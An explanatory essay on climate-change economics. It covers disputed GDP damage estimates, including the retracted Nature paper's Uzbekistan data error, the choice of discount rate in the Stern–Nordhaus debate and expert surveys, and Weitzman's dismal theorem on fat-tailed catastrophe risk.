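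A more basic objection is that these studies should have used global temperature instead of local temperature. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) reports that earlier estimates, all based on local temperature, imply a loss of only 1 to 3 percent of GDP for each degree. These include the estimates of Dell and Burke and their coauthors. Global temperature is more closely tied to extreme weather than a single country's temperature is, and a method that compares countries with one another will miss a shock that hits them all at once.

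In a paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig studied natural ups and downs in global temperature. In the January 2026 version, they estimate that 1 °C of warming reduces world GDP by more than 20 percent in the long run. In the DICE-2023 equation, by comparison, going from 1.5 °C to 2.5 °C costs 1.4 percent of output. When they put their estimates into a standard growth model, Bilal and Känzig get a social cost of carbon of more than $1,200 a ton.

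This approach gives up a lot of data, because the planet has only one average temperature each year. Over 50 years, a panel of 136 countries has up to 6,800 observations of local temperature, but there are only 50 observations of global temperature. The results have also changed between drafts. In November 2024 Bilal and Känzig reported a 12 percent loss per degree and an SCC of $1,367. The later figure is explicitly for the long run, so the two may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase is still larger than the whole effect in the earlier literature. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research center that makes its own damage projections from local data, values the paper as a test of whether local methods miss common shocks, but objects that a single global figure doesn't show which places and industries suffer.

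### The retracted *Nature* paper

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tried to get more information from local temperature by dividing countries into regions. They used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions, and included daily temperature swings and rainfall as well as annual averages. They also tried to measure how long the damage lasts. Earlier researchers had assumed either that it disappears at once or that it continues indefinitely.

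*Nature* published the results in April 2024. According to the Potsdam Institute's *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024), world income in 2050 would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change, even if emissions fell drastically from then on. The annual loss would be six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. In DICE-2023's baseline, by contrast, warming reaches 2.1 °C in 2050 and damage is about 1.5 percent of output.

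The paper was the second most cited climate paper in the media that year. The US government, the World Bank and the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used its analysis and data in financial planning. NGFS (2025) confirmed the network's use of the paper in a statement about its scenarios. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the argument fairly convincing but admitted to "a hard time in believing the results", given that the damage was not fully persistent. The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

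Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the fault by rerunning the analysis with one country removed at a time, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. Only removing Uzbekistan made much difference. It lowered the projected loss by 2050 from 19 to 6 percent, and the loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent.

In the dataset, Uzbekistan's GDP dropped by almost 90 percent in 2000, and in 2010 it rose by more than 90 percent in some regions. World Bank figures show the country's growth staying between −0.2 and 7.7 percent. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) attributes the apparent drop in 2000 to a change of source. The numbers for 1995 to 1999 were United Nations figures that had been wrongly converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of rates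 adjusted for purchasing power. From 2000 on, the numbers came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency.

Christof Schötz, also at the Potsdam Institute, argued in a *Matters Arising* article (Schötz 2025) that the regions contained much less information than their number suggests, a separate problem that would have remained even with perfect data. Kotz and colleagues had calculated their margins of error as if regions were independent. But regions of the same country share a currency, a government and a business cycle, and Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between them in the part of growth that the model leaves unexplained.

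A textbook formula shows how much this matters. A country in the dataset has about 20 regions. For estimating an average, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 are worth:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) = about 1.5 independent regions

How much information a regression loses also depends on how temperature varies between regions, but it does lose some. When Schötz grouped the data to allow for these correlations, annual mean temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. Kotz and colleagues had reported that the effects of high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but Schötz's correction moved that date beyond 2100. The damage may not be zero, but researchers can't distinguish it from chance using this dataset.

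The Potsdam researchers accepted most of the criticism and published a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a term for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new dollar figures.

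| | Original paper | Original method without Uzbekistan | Authors' revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 6% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | not reported | 6–31% |
| Annual loss in 2005 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power | $38 trillion | not reported | $32 trillion |
| Loss compared with cost of a 2 °C limit | 6 times | not reported | 5 times |

The central estimate barely moved, which the authors took as support for their conclusions. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method as well as the data, and compared this with altering an experiment "to get the answer you want". The new method may well be better, and the authors report that removing Uzbekistan now changes the result much less. But they chose the new method after they knew what the old one gave without Uzbekistan, so the agreement with their first result is weaker evidence than it looks.

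Schötz was not satisfied either, and told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored many strong correlations. The authors replied that correlation fades with distance. Schötz's figures may explain why both sides could believe they were right. Regions more than 1,000 km apart show almost no correlation if they are in different countries, but a correlation of 0.66, as strong as for close neighbors, if they are in the same country. A 500 km cutoff therefore treats distant parts of China or the United States as unrelated, even though their economies rise and fall together.

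The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. *Nature* had decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors said they would submit a new version for review.

Defenders of the field point out that ordinary scientific checking uncovered the error. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* adds that the institute's own projections, from different data, agree with the retracted paper in sign and order of magnitude. It also cites Hopper's criticism that Kotz and colleagues probably exaggerated the damage by adding up lagged effects over many years without letting them fade. This criticism returns to the question of level and growth effects, which correcting the Uzbek data doesn't settle.

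Researchers still use regional data. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* kept the same dataset but replaced its regional figures for Uzbekistan with national ones. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner (November 2026), estimates how growth responds to daily temperatures in 1,659 regions. It finds that the usual practice of assuming that every day of the year warms by the same amount understates the damage. Allowing for differences between seasons lowers annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16 percent of the damage under the usual method.

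Published estimates still range from almost nothing to 60 percent of world GDP, according to an article in ProMarket, an economics publication. The article also reports an argument that more historical data will not narrow this range. The top of the range is close to the retracted paper's figure for 2100. Even without that paper, the estimates conflict, since a loss of 20 percent per degree is incompatible with a loss of 1 to 3 percent.

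### Building up damage sector by sector

Another way to estimate damage is to study how warming affects particular things, such as harvests, deaths, energy use and coastal property, and then add up the results. Researchers can measure each effect in its own units before converting it into money, and the causes are easier to understand than those behind a correlation between temperature and GDP.

Pindyck accepted in 2013 that economists had done considerable work of this kind. Robert Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Daigee Shaw had studied the effect on American agriculture in 1994, allowing for adaptation. Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts had found in 2009 that crop yields in the United States respond non-linearly to heat and that warming would severely damage them. Olivier Deschênes and Michael Greenstone had used year-to-year changes in the weather to study its effect on deaths. But Pindyck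 denied that these studies had much to do with the damage functions in IAMs.

Newer models such as GIVE and DSCIM build their damage estimates from sector studies, and Barrage and Nordhaus report that the resulting SCC is quite close to the one from DICE-2023 when the discount rates match. This agreement is evidence against the claim that the numbers are invented. But it tests the damage function only indirectly, because an SCC also depends on the model's climate and growth assumptions, and differences in one part can cancel differences in another.

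The sector studies also extrapolate somewhat beyond the warming that has already happened. A farm in a cool region that warms by 3 °C may come to resemble existing farms somewhere hotter, and researchers can observe what those farms grow and earn. They have no such comparison for the hottest places on Earth. Yearly swings in the weather provide a cleaner comparison, but they are small and brief. People may adapt to a lasting change by moving or planting different crops, which would make the damage smaller than the swings suggest. But they may also cope with a single drought by draining a reservoir that repeated droughts would leave empty, which would make the damage larger.

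Adding up local effects can also understate the total damage. A country with a failed harvest can import food at a price that hardly changes, but not if harvests fail everywhere in the same year. Bilal and Känzig found much the same gap in studies of local temperature. The sum also omits harms that no one has studied, and a model built from four or five sectors leaves out most of what Barrage and Nordhaus covered with their 0.5 percent.

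Modelers can now use observations to defend a damage estimate for warming of 2 or 3 °C, even if they disagree about its size. Pindyck's objection still holds for higher temperatures. No modern economy has been through a rise of 5 °C, so the data don't cover what happens in the 20 or 50 years after one. Modelers can't determine from sector studies whether 6 °C would reduce world output by an eighth or by half.

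## Choosing the discount rate

Even if economists agreed on the damage at every temperature, they would still have to decide how much a dollar lost in 2120 matters today. Much of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide falls on people who are not yet born, so the social cost of carbon (SCC) depends heavily on the discount rate. In DICE-2023, the SCC rises more when the discount rate falls from 4 to 2 percent than when the damage estimate triples.

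### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from an equation named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote about saving in 1928:

R = δ + ηg

A future dollar counts for less partly because of pure time preference (δ) and partly because future people will be richer and need it less (ηg), where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

The rule follows from the welfare function in DICE. For someone who already consumes c, one more dollar raises utility by c^(−η). If people become twice as rich, the extra dollar does half as much good when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. Suppose that consumption grows steadily at rate g. After t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), so a dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it does now. Pure time preference reduces this by a further e^(−δt). The weight on a dollar t years away is therefore:

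e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

This weight shrinks at a yearly rate of δ + ηg, which is R.

Someone who dislikes inequality will choose a high η, but if future people are richer, a high η means doing less for them. Pindyck notes that η also measures aversion to risk, so a high η can be a reason to do more. But in most models the second effect outweighs the first only if η is above about 4.

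### Stern and Nordhaus

The rule became the center of a public dispute after the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government in 2007 that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, in a book the following year, recommended starting slowly. Their inputs were very different:

| | δ | η | g | R | Value today of $100 of harm in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
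| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about 50 cents |

The figures for Nordhaus come from Pindyck. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists a δ of 1 percent and an R of 5 percent instead, which would make the harm worth 76 cents.

The difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as being about δ. The rest comes from η and g. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his discount rate would have been 4.1 percent, and $100 of harm in a century would have been worth $1.80 today, still far below Stern's $25.

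Pindyck wrote that Stern's conclusions were consistent with an SCC above $200 per ton of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus's with $20 or less. The figure for Stern looks too high. According to an editorial by Yohe and coauthors, Stern's review reported an SCC of $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, the average of 1,000 runs of the PAGE model, so the gap was probably closer to four to one than ten to one. Confusion between units may have contributed to the error, because $85 per ton of carbon dioxide equals more than $310 per ton of carbon.

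Either gap is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference in the value of harm a century away. The SCC also includes harm in the near future, where the discount rate matters less. Today, $100 of harm ten years away is worth $87 at Stern's rate and $59 at Nordhaus's.

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does and what abatement costs. Pindyck agreed with critics who thought Stern's assumptions about all of these, and about discounting, fell outside the usual range. But Greaves attributes Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about how much to cut emissions almost entirely to the discount rate.

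### How the SCC responds to the rate

Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with a range of constant rates. The results support Greaves's view that the discount rate could have produced most of the gap by itself:

| Constant discount rate | SCC for a ton emitted in 2020 | SCC for a ton emitted in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | $74 |
| 4% | $49 | $107 |
| 3% | $87 | $172 |
| 2% | $176 | $302 |
| 1% | $485 | $695 |

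All figures are in 2019 dollars. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent multiplies the 2020 figure by 5.5, and lowering it to 1 percent multiplies it by 15. A low rate also makes society save more in the model, so the economy grows faster and emissions are higher in the early years.

The one-ton example worked by hand earlier helps explain why the SCC rises so steeply. Dividing the first year's harm of $0.61 by the gap between the discount rate and the 2 percent growth rate gave $24 at a rate of 4.5 percent. At lower rates it gives:

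$0.61 / (0.03 − 0.02) = $61

$0.61 / (0.025 − 0.02) = $122

Cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent doubles the answer because it halves the gap between the discount rate and the 2 percent growth rate. At a discount rate of 2 percent the gap disappears, so each year's harm is worth as much today as the previous year's, and the sum over all future years is infinite. DICE still gives a finite answer at 1 percent because its economic growth slows and the calculation stops after several centuries.

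The rate also affects how much of the total comes from harm in the distant future. In the example, the first 28 years account for half of the total at a rate of 4.5 percent. That period grows to 69 years at 3 percent and 139 years at 2.5 percent. After 139 years, the DICE baseline has long passed 4 °C, the point beyond which Barrage and Nordhaus warn against relying on their damage function. A low discount rate therefore makes the SCC depend more heavily on the damage estimates with the least evidence.

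The Ramsey rule connects the discount rate and growth, which the example treats as separate choices. If η is 1 and population is steady, R minus the growth rate equals δ. Faster growth makes future harm grow faster but raises the discount rate by the same amount, so δ alone determines how quickly the present value of later harm falls. With Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, half of the total discounted harm would come more than 690 years from now.

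### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus chose his parameters to match what investors earn. In their 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered δ from 1.5 to 1 percent and set η at 1.5, because market interest rates had fallen. The resulting discount rate falls from 4.5 percent in 2020 to 3.4 percent by 2100 as economic growth slows. They presented these choices as descriptive rather than moral, comparing their work to that of a marine biologist, who passes no judgment on what whales eat.

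The main argument for market rates is that money spent on abatement could earn a return somewhere else. If spending $100 on abatement prevents $2,000 of harm a century from now, it returns about 3 percent a year. If the same $100 could earn 5 percent elsewhere, it would grow to about $13,000 over the century, and people then would be better off with the money. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg made a similar argument in 2001, saying that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offered higher returns than preventing climate change.

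Another argument is based on democracy. Interest rates reflect how much people are willing to give up now to have more later, and an elected government should respect that choice instead of imposing its own.

Greaves shows that the Ramsey rule and the argument about returns address different questions. The Ramsey rule tests whether a project is better than spending the money on consumption today. A project that returns 3 percent may pass that test and still be worse than another investment that returns 5 percent. If so, society is saving too little and should make the better investment. But this is an argument against abatement only if someone would actually make that investment and leave the proceeds to people in the next century. If governments would otherwise use the money for tax cuts that people spend on consumption, the return on a hypothetical fund is irrelevant.

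The appeal to democracy is weaker. Market returns measure what an investment earns its owner and leave out costs and benefits to everyone else. Greaves calls it "wildly implausible" to assume that private and social returns are equal. Climate change is a case where they differ, since the owner of a coal plant doesn't pay for the warming it causes. People who save for their own retirement are also not expressing a view on how to treat people living in 2150.

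Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, also objected that economists had applied standard discounting without enough attention to how large the damage might be. The Ramsey rule takes growth, g, as given and works for small changes to it, but severe warming could change g. If consumption per person shrank by 1 percent a year, with η at 1.5 and δ at zero, R would be −1.5 percent, and a dollar of harm in the future would count for more than a dollar of harm today.

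### Deriving the rate from ethics

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later people's welfare less weight. On this view, δ should be zero because curing a headache does the same amount of good in any year. Greaves cites many economists and philosophers who have held this view and reports two further arguments for it.

In one argument, a person named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and nobody else would be affected. A positive δ can still rank the later life as the worse outcome. The other argument concerns whether δ also applies to the past. If it does, a death in 1800 was worse than a death today, which seems absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret choices they now consider right, even if they learn nothing new.

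Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ by arguing that morality allows people to care more about those close to them, as parents do with their children. The usual reply is that this may excuse someone for not doing the most good, but it doesn't make strangers' welfare less valuable. Arrow also calculated that if δ were zero, the present generation would, under plausible conditions, have to save more than two thirds of its income. This is a serious difficulty because the people who benefit would probably be richer than those making the sacrifice.

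A higher η avoids that result without favoring the present as such, and several economists who want δ to be zero have chosen one. An official French report of 2005 set δ at zero, η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, which gives a rate of 4 percent. With the same growth, the DICE draft's δ of 1 percent and η of 1.5 also give 4 percent, so an ethical approach does not have to produce a low rate.

The case for a high η depends on future victims being richer than the people who pay for abatement now. DICE guarantees this by treating everyone alive at a given time as having the same consumption, an assumption Greaves considers far from harmless. But climate damage falls most heavily on poor countries. If someone who consumes $60,000 a year today pays to protect someone who will consume $20,000 a year in 2120, an η of 1 makes the future dollar worth three times as much as the present one, before any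 allowance for δ.

### Uncertain rates and risky investments

All of the rates so far assume that economists know future growth and returns. If they do not, the right rate for distant harm is lower than the average of the possible rates, and it falls as the harm gets further away. This is Weitzman's argument for declining rates. Suppose, for example, that the correct rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent forever, with equal probability.

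| Years ahead | Value of $100 at 1% | Value of $100 at 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.53 | $61.39 | $75.96 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $36.97 | $0.76 | $18.87 | 1.7% |
| 300 | $5.05 | almost nothing | $2.53 | 1.2% |

Society wants to estimate the value of the harm, so it has to average the values, not the rates. For harm in the distant future, almost all of the average comes from the 1 percent case. This effect depends on the uncertainty being long-lasting. If the rate instead jumped between 1 and 5 percent at random each year, the high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the right rate would stay near 3 percent no matter how far in the future the harm occurred.

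In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was skeptical of Stern's low discount rate but argued that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they had thought. That uncertainty is itself a reason to discount distant harm at a lower rate than Nordhaus did in 2008.

Barrage and Nordhaus make a correction of this kind for uncertain growth in DICE-2023. They assume that the long-run growth rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year, and subtract ½ × η² × 0.01² × t from the discount rate for harm t years away. If η is 1, this lowers the rate for harm a century away by half a percentage point, which raises the weight on that harm by about 65 percent.

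When discount rates decline with the time horizon, a planner today applies a low rate to the years around 2126, but a planner in 2126 will apply the higher near-term rate to those same years. The later planner may then abandon the original plan without having learned anything new. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge this problem and interpret the change in rates as the result of learning about growth, but they admit that their simple treatment can't fully capture this.

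Their correction for risk works in the opposite direction, raising the discount rate, and is larger at first. Investors demand a higher return from an asset that pays off mainly when the economy is doing well, since they need the money less then. "Beta" measures how closely an investment shares the risks of the whole economy. DICE-2023 assumes a beta of 0.5 for climate investments, which gives a near-term rate of 4.5 percent. The rate would be 2 percent with a beta of zero and 7 percent with a beta of 1.

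The right beta depends on whether the benefits of abatement are largest when people are rich or when they are poor. Beta is positive if the benefits are largest after rapid growth, which raises emissions and makes the world richer, so that the same warming destroys more dollars. But if severe warming is what makes people poor, abatement acts like insurance, as Pindyck suggested. Beta is then negative, and the rate should be below 2 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for their figure is thin. The choice of rate greatly affects the SCC, which is $176 at a constant 2 percent but below $49 at a constant 4.5 percent.

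### What experts recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed specialists on what rate governments should use for projects that affect future generations. It identified 627 people who had published on the subject in leading economics journals since 2000, and analyzed 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers. Recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent and a mean of 2.27 percent. More than three quarters of the respondents found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Answers to Weitzman's 2001 survey of more than 2,000 economists ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3 percent.

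Respondents agreed less about the reasons. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Most thought both ethics and market returns should influence the rate. Those who relied entirely on market returns tended to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on ethics. Most respondents did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. Their recommended rates were, on average, about a percentage point lower than their own values of δ, η and g implied. Many explained that they had allowed for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of natural goods.

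Since economists have no special authority on the ethical questions, the same team put identical questions to 46 philosophers, and 29 replied. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports an average recommended rate of 2.27 percent, the same as the economists' average, and a median of 2.4 percent. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range accepted 2 percent. Their median for δ was zero, and they put more weight on ethics than the economists did. Many rejected the method of adding up discounted welfare. The published version has a more exact title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

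The agreement among philosophers is weak evidence, because only 15 of them gave any numbers and some questions received as few as 10 answers. Even a fairly large difference between the groups could go undetected. The economists' survey is much stronger evidence, although its respondents chose whether to take part. Drupp and colleagues compared these respondents with people who answered late and found no systematic bias.

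The 4.5 percent in DICE-2023 includes a risk premium, so it isn't directly comparable to the rates experts recommend in these surveys. Drupp and colleagues asked experts for a riskless rate, to apply after adjusting costs and benefits for risk. Barrage and Nordhaus also start from a riskless 2 percent, then add the premium. When Nesje and colleagues put the median expert's answers into another integrated assessment model, the SCC for 2020 came out slightly above $200 a ton.

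### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Pindyck called the discount rate an "arbitrary" input that has a huge effect on the results. He pointed to the range of defensible values as evidence. δ could be 2 to 5 percent based on financial data, or zero based on ethical arguments. He considered an η of about 1 to 3 reasonable as a policy choice. If growth is 2 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent with a δ of zero and an η of 1, but 8 percent with a δ of 2 percent and an η of 3.

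Pindyck also doubted that economics could determine δ. In his example, John saves a tenth of his income for the education of his future grandchildren, while Jane spends everything on sports cars and expensive wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but they would be relying on their own values rather than on economics. Pindyck therefore regarded δ as a policy parameter, which policymakers might reasonably set above zero, at zero or even below it.

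Economists therefore cannot discover the correct δ the way they might discover a country's growth rate. The models are still useful, because a modeler can say that the choice of δ is a value judgment and publish results for other choices. Readers who believe that all generations count equally can then use a different row of the table from readers who do not. The damage from 6 °C of warming, by contrast, is a fact that nobody knows. A modeler can publish results for several guesses, but readers cannot use their values to choose among them.

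The discount rate depends on value judgments, but also on facts about future growth, the beta of climate investments and the persistence of uncertainty about growth. The evidence on these facts is limited, and Pindyck's criticism applies more strongly to them than to δ. Even the range of 1 to 3 percent that most experts accept gives an SCC anywhere from $87 to $485 when DICE-2023 uses those rates directly.

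## Allowing for catastrophe: the dismal theorem and its critics

The DICE results so far all assume a climate sensitivity of 3 °C. The true figure could be much higher, and the world might then reach temperatures for which economists have no damage estimates. Weitzman thought this possibility could matter more for climate policy than the discount rate does. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he formalized this idea as the dismal theorem, which states that under certain conditions the expected cost of a catastrophe is infinite.

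### Why climate sensitivity has a long upper tail

If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming also melts ice, for example, and the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight, which warms the planet further. Suppose that every degree of warming causes another f degrees through such feedbacks. The first 1.2 °C then adds 1.2 × f, which in turn adds 1.2 × f², and so on. If f is below 1, the total is:

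climate sensitivity = λ₀ / (1 − f)

λ₀ is the original 1.2 °C. With f at 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3 °C, and raising f to 0.7 adds only 1 °C. But at 0.8 the sensitivity is already 6 °C, and raising f to 0.9 doubles it to 12 °C. A small error in f therefore becomes a large error in warming when f is high.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) describes how the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker applied this formula. They used a bell curve for the uncertainty about f because f is the sum of many separate feedbacks. The formula turns that bell curve into a distribution for climate sensitivity with a long tail on the high side. Far enough along this tail, a sensitivity twice as high is still a quarter as likely. Such a tail is called fat because probability falls more slowly than exponentially, unlike in the thin tail of a bell curve.

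Two distributions can give moderate warming the same probability but give extreme warming very different probabilities. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a bell curve with a Pareto distribution, a standard example of a fat tail. He gave both a 50 percent chance that climate sensitivity is at least 3 °C and a 15 percent chance that it is at least 4.5 °C.

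| Climate sensitivity | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| At least 10 °C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| At least 12 °C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

For the 2009 paper, Weitzman took his estimates from 22 studies cited in the IPCC's 2007 report, which put the likely range at 2 to 4.5 °C but did not exclude much higher values. He averaged the upper ends of the studies and got a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for the methane and carbon dioxide that warming would release from thawing soils and other natural stores. By one estimate, these releases add 0.067 to f. That would raise a sensitivity of 3 °C only to 3.6 °C, but 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. After rounding, Weitzman assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and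 a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty. If one study has 10 measurements and another has 10,000, a researcher should pool them, and the small study will then hardly affect the result. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this objection. He regarded most of the 22 studies as different models rather than repeated measurements, and thought even a 2 percent chance of more than 10 °C would be worrying.

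Better evidence about feedbacks could greatly reduce the probability in the tail. Suppose that f follows a bell curve centered on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Climate sensitivity then has a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C and a 1.6 percent chance of exceeding 10 °C. Halving the standard deviation reduces these chances to 2 percent and about 1 in 120,000. The tail is still fat by the formal definition, but it contains very little probability.

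### The theorem and its proof

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after all climate damage. He used the same kind of utility function as DICE, in which one more unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). The future is uncertain:

ln C = μ + s × Z

μ is the average, which people know. Z is a random shock with a known distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scale parameter, s, determines how far a shock moves consumption, and nobody knows its value. Weitzman treated it as a loose stand-in for climate sensitivity. People begin with a vague belief about s, in which its probability is proportional to s^(−k), and they update this belief by Bayes' rule after observing n past outcomes.

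The theorem is about how much consumption society would give up today for one more certain unit in the future:

M = β × the expected value of C^(−η)

β is the weight on future welfare. To keep M finite, Weitzman set a floor, D, and valued an extra unit at any lower level of consumption as if consumption were D. He based the floor on the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum implied by what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If V is this value divided by a year's consumption, and η is 2, then:

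D = 1 / (1 + V)

Rough estimates for individuals put V near 100, so D is about 1 percent of today's consumption. But the theorem requires a value for civilization as a whole, which is presumably much larger, and a larger V means a lower floor. Under the theorem, M grows without limit as V increases, for any n and k.

The proof compares how fast the harm grows with s and how fast the probability of s declines.

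1. Hold s fixed. Z has some chance, p, of being at or below some negative number, −z. Expected marginal utility is therefore at least p × e^(−ημ) × e^(ηzs), which grows exponentially with s.
2. Now consider how likely a large s is after n observations. Initial beliefs give it a probability proportional to s^(−k). When s is large, the distribution of outcomes is so wide that every past observation lies near its center, where the probability density is roughly a constant divided by s. So n observations multiply the initial probability by s^(−n), and the result is proportional to s^(−(n+k)).
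3. Multiply the two and add up over all values of s. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of s, so without a floor the sum is infinite. With a floor it is finite, but it rises without limit as the floor approaches zero.

For example, if n + k is 10 and ηz is 1, the product of the two terms is e^s / s^10, which is about 0.000002 when s is 10 and about 53,000 when s is 50. But a standard deviation of 50 in ln C implies that consumption could easily fall to a billionth of a trillionth of its present level. No real economy could shrink that much, so the result depends heavily on the floor.

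Enough data will eventually bring M to its true value if the floor stays fixed. But with any given amount of data, lowering the floor far enough will make M as large as anyone likes. Weitzman worried that, in the case of climate change, people have little data on extreme warming and little idea where the floor should be.

### A numerical example

If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C², which is 1 at today's level of consumption. The table covers three disasters and two guesses about how quickly their chances decline, and it leaves out β.

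| Loss of consumption | Value of an extra unit | Chance, slow decline | Adds to M | Chance, fast decline | Adds to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

With the slow decline, each less likely disaster adds more to M than the one before. M is about 1.1 if the modeler stops at a loss of 90 percent, 2.1 at 99 percent and 12.1 at 99.9 percent, and the next row would add another 100. With the fast decline, M stays close to 1.1 however many rows the modeler adds. M levels off only if the chance falls by more than a factor of 100 from one row to the next, because the value of an extra unit rises by that factor.

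Under the theorem's assumptions, the chances eventually decline too slowly because they fall with a power of the logarithm of consumption, not with a power of consumption itself. If that power is 10, the chance falls by a factor of about 1,000 from the first row to the second, but by factors of only 58 and 18 over the next two steps. More data would raise the power and delay the point at which the decline becomes too slow, but could not eliminate that point.

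Weitzman warned that computer simulations can easily miss such a tail. If the slow decline is correct and a modeler runs a model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, the chance that any run includes the 99.9 percent loss is about 10 percent. Most such simulations would therefore leave out the largest contribution in the table.

### Nordhaus on asteroids and past disasters

Nordhaus objected that the utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Suppose the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would kill everyone. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10 billion, or any smaller chance above zero. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. Nordhaus also complained that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters.

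Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an unlimited amount. In the 2011 article he called infinity "a side show" that had distracted people from his main point. A modeler can easily make the amount finite by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but its size may then depend on how the modeler does this.

Weitzman also denied that the list of catastrophes was endless. He counted about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and argued that people know much more about some of them than about climate change. For example, astronomers can study asteroid orbits and past collisions. An asteroid impact large enough to occur only once in 100 million years has a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening in the next two centuries, whereas Weitzman guessed that warming above 20 °C had a 1 percent chance.

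He suggested that each of these dangers might deserve its own cost-benefit analysis. But Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would pass its own cost-benefit analysis. In an extreme case, ten policies that each cost a tenth of consumption would leave people nothing to live on. How much to spend on climate change therefore depends partly on what else threatens the world.

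Nordhaus then asked whether real disasters are frequent enough at the extremes to make M infinite. He used a simplified version of the problem, in which consumption itself follows a power law, as in the numerical example. In this version, M is infinite only if the tail is very fat or η is very high. Weitzman's theorem instead places the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes M infinite for any positive η.

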